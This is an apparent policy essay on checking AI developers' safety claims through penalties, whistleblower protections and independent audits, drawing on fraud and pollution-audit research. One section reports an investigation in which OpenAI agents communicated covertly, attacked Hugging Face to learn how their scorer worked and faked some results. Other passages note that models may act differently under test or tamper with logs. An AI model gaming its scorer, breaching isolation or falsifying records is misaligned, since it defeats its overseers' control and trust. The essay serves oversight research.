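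A developer that sells to the government also faces the False Claims Act. Anyone who knows that a company lied to obtain federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. If a contract required a safety test and the developer made up the result, then billed for the model, an employee could bring such a case. A false statement in a voluntary risk report would rarely be enough, since government payments don't usually depend on such reports.

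### OpenAI's exit agreements

Legal protection does little for employees who think a contract forbids them to speak. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

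OpenAI backed down within days, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known of the clause. The company told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, released most of them from the promise, and removed the term from its standard exit papers.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve illegal conduct. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to give up whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy upheld employees' right to make protected disclosures.

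The SEC has punished similar terms at other companies. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation. In September 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to waive whistleblower awards. The same month, the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that restricted what employees could disclose. The SEC did not need to find an employee whom the terms had silenced.

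SB 53 now forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting to the authorities. The federal bill would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues consider this too weak, because an employee who does not know that a clause is void will still obey it. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and prohibit the clause itself. They are right about the mechanism, since a company loses nothing by including an unenforceable clause and may never have to defend it in court.

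None of this gives staff a general right to speak publicly. A developer can still forbid an employee to tell a journalist how many operations a training run used, and it has good reason to, because rivals could also use that number.

The law also cannot remove doubt about why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any connection with her objections. She denied the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as a warning to other staff, and it may deter those considering a report of their own, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

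### Shares, visas and small teams

The standard remedy suits AI company staff poorly because much of their pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. New employees usually earn their shares over several years and normally lose any they haven't yet earned, called *unvested* shares, when the job ends.

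Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 a year in cash and has $6 million in shares that would vest evenly over three years. Her employer dismisses her for reporting a false figure, and she wins her case two years later. She has lost $560,000 in cash and $4 million in shares. If the court counts only cash as pay, doubling it gives her about $1.1 million, less than a quarter of her loss. If it also counts the shares, she gets about $9.1 million. Even if the court counts only cash as pay, she might recover the shares as ordinary damages, but Gitau and colleagues describe the law as unsettled, and a California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages.

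Owning shares also discourages employees from speaking up when they face no retaliation. If news of the false figure lowered the share price by 5 percent, the engineer would lose $300,000 on paper. But a colleague who has already earned and sold her shares may be rich enough to speak up whatever the company does. Anthropic's listing probably made both kinds of employee more common.

People on work visas may have to leave the country if they are dismissed. Existing protections mainly address pay and position, and winning a claim two years later comes too late for someone who has already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose giving these workers temporary permission to stay and work while their complaints are pending.

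Even an anonymous channel offers little protection when few people know the information being leaked. If only six people have seen the table with a model's true refusal rate, the company has at most six suspects when that rate leaks. In other cases, nobody has the whole figure. One team may record the main training run, another the fine-tuning, and a lawyer the number that goes to the state. Each part looks normal on its own, so nobody can tell that the reported number is false without adding up the teams' figures.

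Developers restrict access to protect their models from theft, so an employee who looks up a colleague's logs to check a suspicion may break a security rule and give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't entitle them to search systems they have no permission to use.

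Whistleblowers have separate channels for reporting concerns about classified work. An engineer who helps a developer build a model for an intelligence agency can't send its classified test results to California's Attorney General. She would normally need to go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee by an authorised route. Those recipients may be well placed to judge a danger to national security, but they don't enforce SB 53. The EU Directive also leaves rules on classified information in place.

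### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on insiders comes from other industries and mostly concerns accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the company's management did not reveal, employees exposed about 17 percent, industry regulators and the media about 13 percent each, and the SEC about 7 percent.

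Awards seem to make a large difference. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore seek awards by suing under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. This does not prove that awards caused all of the gap, because health care differs in other ways. For example, a nurse who sees a bill for treatment that nobody gave has unusually clear evidence of fraud.

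The 41 percent is also a share of exposed frauds, not the chance that a fraud is exposed. To estimate how much awards might raise detection, suppose that without them employees expose 14 of every 100 frauds that come out, and others expose 86. If awards raised the employees' share to 41 percent and others still exposed 86, employees would expose about 60, bringing the total to 146, an increase of almost half. A developer's chance of being fined for a lie would then rise from, say, 10 percent to nearly 15 percent, and the fine needed to deter it would fall from ten times its gain to about seven times. This probably overstates the effect of awards, since employees may sometimes expose a fraud just before a journalist would have.

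Among the employees whom the study could identify by name, 82 percent were fired, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly after blowing the whistle. People who kept their names secret may have done better, so the figure does not describe whistleblowers in general. But it suggests that laws against retaliation do not prevent most retaliation.

In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested more directly whether the financial risk of retaliation keeps employees quiet. They used changes in state unemployment benefits, which replace some of the income people lose with their jobs. When benefits became more generous, workers filed more complaints about workplace safety with the federal regulator. The design is useful because a change in benefits affects what workers stand to lose without making their workplaces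 more dangerous. However, these workers had much less money at stake than AI engineers do. California's maximum unemployment benefit of $450 a week would make little difference to someone with $6 million in unvested shares.

### Deterrence and enforcement

Whistleblowers might also prevent false reports by making companies more careful. Jaron Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), studied companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the US government under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He compared them with similar companies that had no complaint. After a complaint, the companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

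However, complaints don't arise at random. A company with unusually bad accounts may attract both a complaint and a new finance director, who would have corrected them even without the complaint. Wilde's comparison group reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Researchers also cannot count misreporting that a company has learned to hide better.

In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested whether whistleblower awards reduce fraud. Before the SEC's award programme began, several states already had false-claims laws under which an insider could earn an award if a company had defrauded a state pension fund that held its shares. The federal programme changed little for companies already exposed to these laws, so Berger and Lee compared them with companies that were newly exposed to awards. They found that the likelihood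 of fraud in the newly exposed group fell by roughly 12 to 22 percent relative to the others.

If 10 in every 100 companies would otherwise commit fraud, a fall of that size means about eight or nine still do. That is a real benefit from a programme funded by sanctions, but most of the fraud remains. The study estimates fraud from exposed cases and warning signs in company accounts, because nobody observes the true number.

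The evidence that insiders help is clearest once an investigation has begun. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call, Gerald Martin, Nathan Sharp and Jaron Wilde, 2018) compared federal cases that involved a whistleblower with cases that did not. Penalties in the whistleblower cases were about $90 million higher for companies and about $50 million higher for individuals, prison sentences were about two years longer, and enforcers began proceedings sooner.

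Part of this may be selection. The worst frauds harm more people and involve more employees, so they are more likely to produce both a whistleblower and a heavy penalty. The study controlled for the size of the fraud and other measurable differences. SB 53 would not allow an extra $90 million unless a court counted many violations. The speed and the evidence of what people at the company knew could still carry over.

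### How AI safety reports differ from accounts

Accounting fraud leaves evidence that an employee can recognise. Invoices and bank statements help to establish whether a sale took place, and accounting rules determine when the company may record the revenue. A clerk who finds an invoice for goods that never left the warehouse knows that something is wrong, and so does the official she sends it to.

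Training compute comes closest to this. The developer has logs, and an outsider with those and the counting rule can calculate the total. The studies of accounting fraud are therefore a fair guide to what a whistleblower could do about a false compute figure, if someone at the company has seen enough of the total.

An incident count can be hard to prove wrong, because the whistleblower and the company may disagree about whether an event was an incident even if the transcripts show exactly what the model did. Weak tests are also often hard to recognise, unlike invented results. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 simple questions about biological weapons, gets a refusal each time and reports a refusal rate of 100 percent. An employee thinks an expert could get round the safeguards in an afternoon. She may be right, but the reported rate is accurate, and her manager can present the dispute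 as an ordinary disagreement between scientists.

A whistleblower law cannot make people notice an error, and even the people involved may be unaware of one. In Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, the company counted one participant's missing answer as a negative. That participant would not have known of the miscount without seeing the analysis.

Some differences between AI and other industries make whistleblowing more likely in AI. Safety researchers often chose their employer because they care about the risks, and they may speak up without the prospect of an award. Their skills are scarce, so they can find another job more easily than most corporate whistleblowers. But they may also be unusually loyal to a company they believe is safer than its rivals, and reluctant to give those rivals an advantage.

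### Should informants about AI safety earn awards?

The case for awards is strongest where an employee has clear evidence and a lot to lose. An award could compensate her for the loss of shares, which a court might ignore, and she would not have to show that the company had punished her. Awards would also weaken any conspiracy to lie, since each person who knows of the lie could earn money by reporting it first.

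SB 53's penalties are too low to fund whistleblower awards like the SEC's. Thirty percent of the maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, less than seven months of median pay at Anthropic. A single maximum fine also would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions above $1 million. A share of Anthropic's maximum EU fine for 2026 could reach $41 million, but EU law provides no such award. California would need larger fines or a fund that paid informants regardless of the fine.

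Critics expect whistleblower awards to attract false alarms. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people. The gap between those numbers exaggerates the problem, because two people sent more than half of the tips and awards usually come years after the tip. Still, an office with only a few AI specialists could miss a serious warning among hundreds of weak ones.

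The research is more favourable to awards than critics suggest. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the stronger incentives in health care led to more frivolous suits. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims Act produced more suits and a larger share that ended in a settlement. An informant who earns nothing unless the government wins has a reason to avoid weak cases. In AI, the same rule would encourage informants to report provable lies rather than dangers that no law yet prohibits. An employee who thinks a biological-weapons test was too easy would earn nothing, although her warning might be more important than a report of a false compute figure.

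Leaks are a more serious objection for AI than for accounting, because stolen model weights could let a hostile government or a criminal run the model without safeguards. The prospect of an award might encourage employees to copy more than they need. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by protecting only the copying that is reasonably necessary for the report. For example, an employee needs the training logs, not the weights, to prove that a compute figure is false. Agencies also need secure storage for what they receive, which Congress and the states would have to fund.

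Employers also worry that staff will save their information for the government instead of telling a manager who could fix the problem sooner. The SEC's rules are meant to prevent this. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as received on the date of the internal report. It can also increase an award for using the internal channel or reduce it for an unreasonable delay in reporting. By the SEC's count, about four in five of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter at work, but that figure doesn't cover informants who received no award.

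Internal reports are worth protecting for their own sake. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied records from the largest provider of company hotlines and found that companies whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. Heavy hotline use may be a sign of good management rather than its cause. But neither a developer nor a regulator should take a lack of internal reports about the developer's safety figures as proof that the figures are right.

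## What audits add and how they fail

An employee can report only what she knows, and sometimes nobody at a company knows a figure is wrong. An auditor starts from the records. To check an AI developer's report, the auditor would compare the claimed training compute with the machines' records, rerun some of the tests, trace the incident count back to raw transcripts and check that the company used the same definitions throughout.

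### Reconciling a compute figure

Suppose the developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations, when the true total was 2 × 10^26, had rented 50,000 chips for 116 days, according to its cloud provider's bills. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second, together they could have done about 5 × 10^26 in that time. Chips never run at full speed for long, because they wait for data and for each other. At 40 percent of the maximum, a plausible rate for a large training run, the total is 2 × 10^26. The company's figure would be right only if the chips had averaged about 18 percent of the maximum.

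The company may have an innocent explanation, such as having spent half of the rented time on experiments or serving customers. To test it, the auditor needs the cluster's job logs, which record which program ran on which chips and when. The auditor can also estimate the total from the model itself. A common rule of thumb is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), times the number of tokens in training. One trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens give about 2 × 10^26 operations.

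Auditors cannot use bills and logs to detect a training run on machines they don't know about. They can look for unexplained payments in the company's accounts and ask known cloud providers directly, but neither check would find a run in the developer's own data centres, where it pays no one for chip time. For those runs, auditors can use only chip purchases and electricity use, which give a rough upper limit on the amount of computing.

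The auditor never needs the model weights for any of this. But the model's size and the amount of training data are also trade secrets, so the developer has a legitimate reason to control who sees them.

### Rerunning tests and recounting incidents

To check a refusal rate, the auditor needs the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, the requests and the rules for scoring the answers. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of 5,000 dangerous requests, and the auditor reruns 200 of them at random. If the report is right, the model should refuse about 196, and it would refuse fewer than 190 by chance in less than one of every 300 such checks. If it refuses only 170, the figure is wrong or something has changed since the test.

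An auditor who only reruns the company's own requests can't tell whether they were hard enough. A developer that asked its model 200 simple questions about biological weapons would pass this check, so the auditor would also have to write new requests.

Random sampling works badly for rare events. Anthropic's first count of three incidents came from six test runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, an auditor would have had to read roughly 55,000. In practice, the auditor would have to search all the runs with an AI tool and then test the tool, for example by mixing in transcripts of known break-ins to see whether it finds them.

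The auditor would also have to check that nothing had been left out. Anthropic's first scan missed a whole set of transcripts. Someone who compared the list of scanned transcripts with a separate record of every test launched could have noticed the gap in July. Even complete logs can be inaccurate if an agent has tampered with them.

Checking definitions takes less computing, but the auditor needs the written definition in force on each date and staff who can explain how they applied it. If a company counted test runs last year and incidents this year, the auditor can recalculate both years using the same definition. An auditor with the individual answers to Anthropic's survey of 16 staff would have found that one was missing. Deciding whether "below 50 percent" was a sensible lowest option requires a judgement about the survey rather than a check of the arithmetic. In *Frontier AI Auditing*,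 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors both to verify a company's claims and to evaluate its practices against relevant standards.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting plants pay their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' honesty comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 plants.

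The old system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

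Engineers from independent colleges then measured the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had also placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant passes without its result looking suspiciously good. The engineers' readings put 19 percent of plants in that band. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that the plant complied.

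For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers changed the terms:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

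False readings of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly five in every hundred. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new terms applied, so the improvement came from the terms rather than the auditors' character.

The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The regulator was also willing to act on evidence of violations. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once as a punishment. Accurate audits would probably have changed much less under a regulator that never punished anyone.

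The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not apply in other industries. The comparison with AI is closest for training compute, where a second auditor can repeat the calculation from the same logs. It is weaker for judgements such as whether a model could escape its developer's control, because honest experts may disagree and no measurement can settle the question.

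### Records that someone else keeps

A tax authority can also discourage false figures by getting the number from someone other than the taxpayer. In Denmark employers report wages directly to the authority, so an employee who declares a lower salary contradicts a record it already has. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom the researchers had selected at random for a thorough audit. The working-paper version put the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for income that third parties reported and 37 percent for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Third parties reported about 95 percent of all income.

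NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes Denmark's low overall tax evasion more to outside records of income than to moral reluctance to cheat. The evidence is strong but not perfect, because the experiment randomised which taxpayers faced an audit, not which income had an outside record. Someone who wants to hide income may choose work that pays in cash, so some of the gap in evasion between self-reported income and income with an outside record may reflect who earns self-reported income. Auditors also miss some cash payments, which would make the true gap wider.

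In the following year of the experiment, randomly chosen taxpayers received letters threatening an audit. Letters that announced a high probability of an audit brought in substantial extra revenue. A credible threat of an audit can therefore make people report more accurately before any audit takes place.

In AI, the closest equivalent of an employer's wage report is a cloud provider's record of the chips a developer rented. The provider wants payment for every hour, so it has a reason not to undercount. If regulators received these records directly, a developer would need the provider's help to report half the compute it used. But the provider may be less neutral than a Danish employer, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, while also selling them computing. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so there is no outside record of much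 of their computing.

Refusal rates have no such record at all, and incidents have one only if the victim keeps good logs.

### Volkswagen and Wirecard

Outsiders can sometimes expose a false figure without seeing the company's records. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed the official laboratory tests because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls until it ended.

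The researchers were not trying to catch Volkswagen. The company blamed technical problems, but regulators kept testing and eventually threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about 16 months after the researchers published their results.

Customers and academics can test a released AI model and discover that its refusal rate is lower than the developer claimed, particularly if they use it as ordinary customers would and not as the developer's test did. Realistic conditions also matter because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody programmed it to. But outsiders cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally, and testing cannot show how many incidents have already occurred.

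Fraud at Wirecard, a German payments company, lasted for years even though its auditor, EY, had access to its accounts. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held for it in the Philippines probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money to confirm the balance. It had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who claimed to manage the accounts.

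Another auditor helped to end the fraud. After the newspaper's reporting, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special audit, and KPMG could not verify much of the company's business. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts after two Philippine banks said that documents bearing their names were false. Asking a bank directly was enough to expose the fraud, and EY could have done so years earlier.

An AI auditor who accepted a screenshot of a compute dashboard would make the same mistake. The auditor should get the compute bill directly from the cloud provider and choose which logs to open. An audit that relies on documents the company has selected mostly repeats the company's own claims.

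### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026 METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, and many had received impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the program that scored their work, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents had also faked some recorded results in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators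 saw were small tests of the method.

Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers, which showed the intrusion but not the agents' reasoning or their messages to one another. An ordinary employee might not have known it either, because a single transcript could be millions of tokens long.

OpenAI first supplied an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of 1,196, and they substantially revised their report. To check whether the new set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Anthropic's July scan of its own transcripts needed a similar completeness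 check.

METR lists its limits unusually frankly:

- OpenAI chose the period, which ended on July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date.
- The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigation therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control.
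- The investigators could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model involved.
- They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the hacking exercises.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the terms of the arrangement. METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions had gone.

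METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Taking no fee avoided the worst of the Gujarat problem, but METR still depended on an invitation. It acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from admitting outsiders had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* directed all his criticism at OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed that outsiders also examine which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's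 remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

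Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

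| | Gujarat, old terms | Gujarat, new terms | Illinois, engrossed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Can the fee depend on the result? | In practice, yes | Only on accuracy | No |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required |

The rule on fees removes the crudest incentive for auditors to please their clients, but a developer can still hire a more accommodating auditor the following year. An audit firm that wants to keep a valuable client therefore still has a reason to be accommodating.

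The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act, describe material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. That section covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks, and bans materially false or misleading statements about them. An auditor would therefore have reason to test a published refusal rate. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so on this wording the auditor would not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations.

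A company that understates its compute or revenue enough to stay below the thresholds also escapes the audit, and nobody is required to audit its claim that the law does not apply to it.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency also receive the redacted copy. It is unclear whether they could demand the full report. The text grants them access "with redactions" but also protects any unredacted report they hold from public disclosure.

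### California's registry and the voluntary promises

California has started building a supply of AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1 and sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. These organizations must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

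Since the framework is voluntary, a developer that wants an assessment will presumably choose the organisation, pay it and agree with it on what to check and publish. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request an assessment. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements. The registry could help with such requirements, because a state that wanted to assign auditors at random would need a list to draw from.

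The White House accord of September 29 is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. But no court can enforce it, so it cannot compel a company to replace a lenient auditor or publish an unwelcome finding.

Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who is present all year, unlike an annual auditor, can see a test before anyone knows its result. But the company still decides whom to invite and can withdraw the invitation, and working closely with its staff could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass them. The public may also learn the evaluator's conclusion but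 little of the evidence, as with METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace Illinois's audit duty with outside assessments of the largest developers. The first things to check in any new version are who selects and pays the assessors, and whether they report to the government or the developer.

### Are audits worth the trouble?

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more cannot replace audits, because many of the details that would settle a question about safety are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can examine them in confidence and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use, as auditors already do with companies' financial accounts. The argument is persuasive for figures such as training compute and incident counts, where the evidence exists but the public will never see it. Several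 of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if the law required more assessments.

They propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to internal information and covers the whole company. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. For now, an auditor can confirm that a figure agrees with the records the auditor saw, but cannot guarantee that the company disclosed every record.

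Cost is the weakest objection to auditing companies of this size. METR used $400,000 of computing in six days, which is 0.08 percent of the revenue at which Illinois classes a developer as large. Staff time and delay could cost far more, particularly if an audit had to come before each launch. An annual audit avoids delaying launches but goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, so readers would have learned little about the second from a report on the first. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after a major release or incident.

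Developers have better reason to worry that audits will leak their secrets. Every auditor who can read training logs is another person whom a rival or a foreign government might bribe or hack. Developers can reduce the risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site, and most checks do not require access to the model weights. But an auditor who cannot copy an invoice may find it hard to ask the cloud provider whether it is genuine, and EY neglected this kind of outside confirmation.

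The lack of agreed standards is harder to solve. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but there is no agreed way to calculate a refusal rate or decide what counts as an incident. An auditor may then have to judge a company against the company's own framework, which is easy to satisfy if it is vague. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI auditors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law instead provides for working groups to help identify standards.

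There may also be too few auditors, which makes capture more likely. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, enough for the researchers to assign them at random and have someone else repeat their work. Far fewer organisations have examined a frontier developer from the inside, and they depend on the same few companies for access. If a state excluded everyone with ties to those companies, the remaining auditors might not understand the logs.

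Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, imposing waiting periods on people who move between developers and audit firms, and creating a body to audit the auditors. They also say that other ways of paying for audits urgently need exploring. A state could copy Gujarat's model by charging each developer a fixed fee, assigning the auditor from a registry and paying a second team to repeat part of the work. It would not need many more experts at first, because it could begin with compute figures, which engineers experienced with large data centres can check even if they have never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

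## Three reported figures tested against penalties, insiders and audits

An auditor can recalculate training compute from logs and bills, but other reported figures are much harder to check. The three below are hypothetical, and each comes from a different developer:

- 9 × 10^25 operations of training compute, just under California's threshold of 10^26
- 12 loss-of-control incidents in a year
- a test result said to show that a model is below its developer's danger threshold

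### The compute figure

The first developer had revenue of $2 billion last year. Its main training run took 7 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9 × 10^25. It had also used an older model to write practice problems for the new one. That took another 3 × 10^25 operations, and the developer kept only the best tenth of the problems.

The total depends on whether the practice problems count. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications, but its text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) does not mention data that a model generates for training. The EU's rules are clearer. The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells providers to include the computing used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even for samples they threw away. That method gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26.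 Counting only the problems the developer kept would give 9.3 × 10^25.

The guidelines let providers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model whose answers are used to train a smaller one. They also accept an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A report of 9 × 10^25 could therefore stand for anything from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. This hardly matters in the EU, where the threshold is 10^25, but California's threshold lies inside that range, so a provider could report a figure that the Commission accepts and still be covered by SB 53.

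SB 53 would penalize the developer for the missing documents but not for the false number. If it owed one framework, one transparency report and four quarterly summaries, the maximum fine would be $6 million. If staying outside the act saved the developer $3 million, that fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 50 percent. The Commission could fine it up to $60 million, or 3 percent of turnover, for a careless answer to a formal question, and knowingly lying in a federal survey would be a crime.

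The engineers who run the clusters would know the true total, and the people who pay the cloud bills could work out much of it. So could staff at the cloud provider. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose protecting these staff as whistleblowers too. Without an informant, a regulator could compare estimates made by different methods, including one based on electricity use. According to the study, estimates based on the hardware and on the model's size can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. The comparison could expose a developer that reports a tenth of the true total, but it can't settle a case this close to the threshold. It also fails if the company supplies false inputs that agree with one another.

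Cloud providers' records are better evidence, but a developer can split its training among several providers. About three-quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, where the Commission would need other governments' help to demand records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for the records as proof of compliance. Anyone who receives a figure just under a threshold could reasonably ask for that proof.

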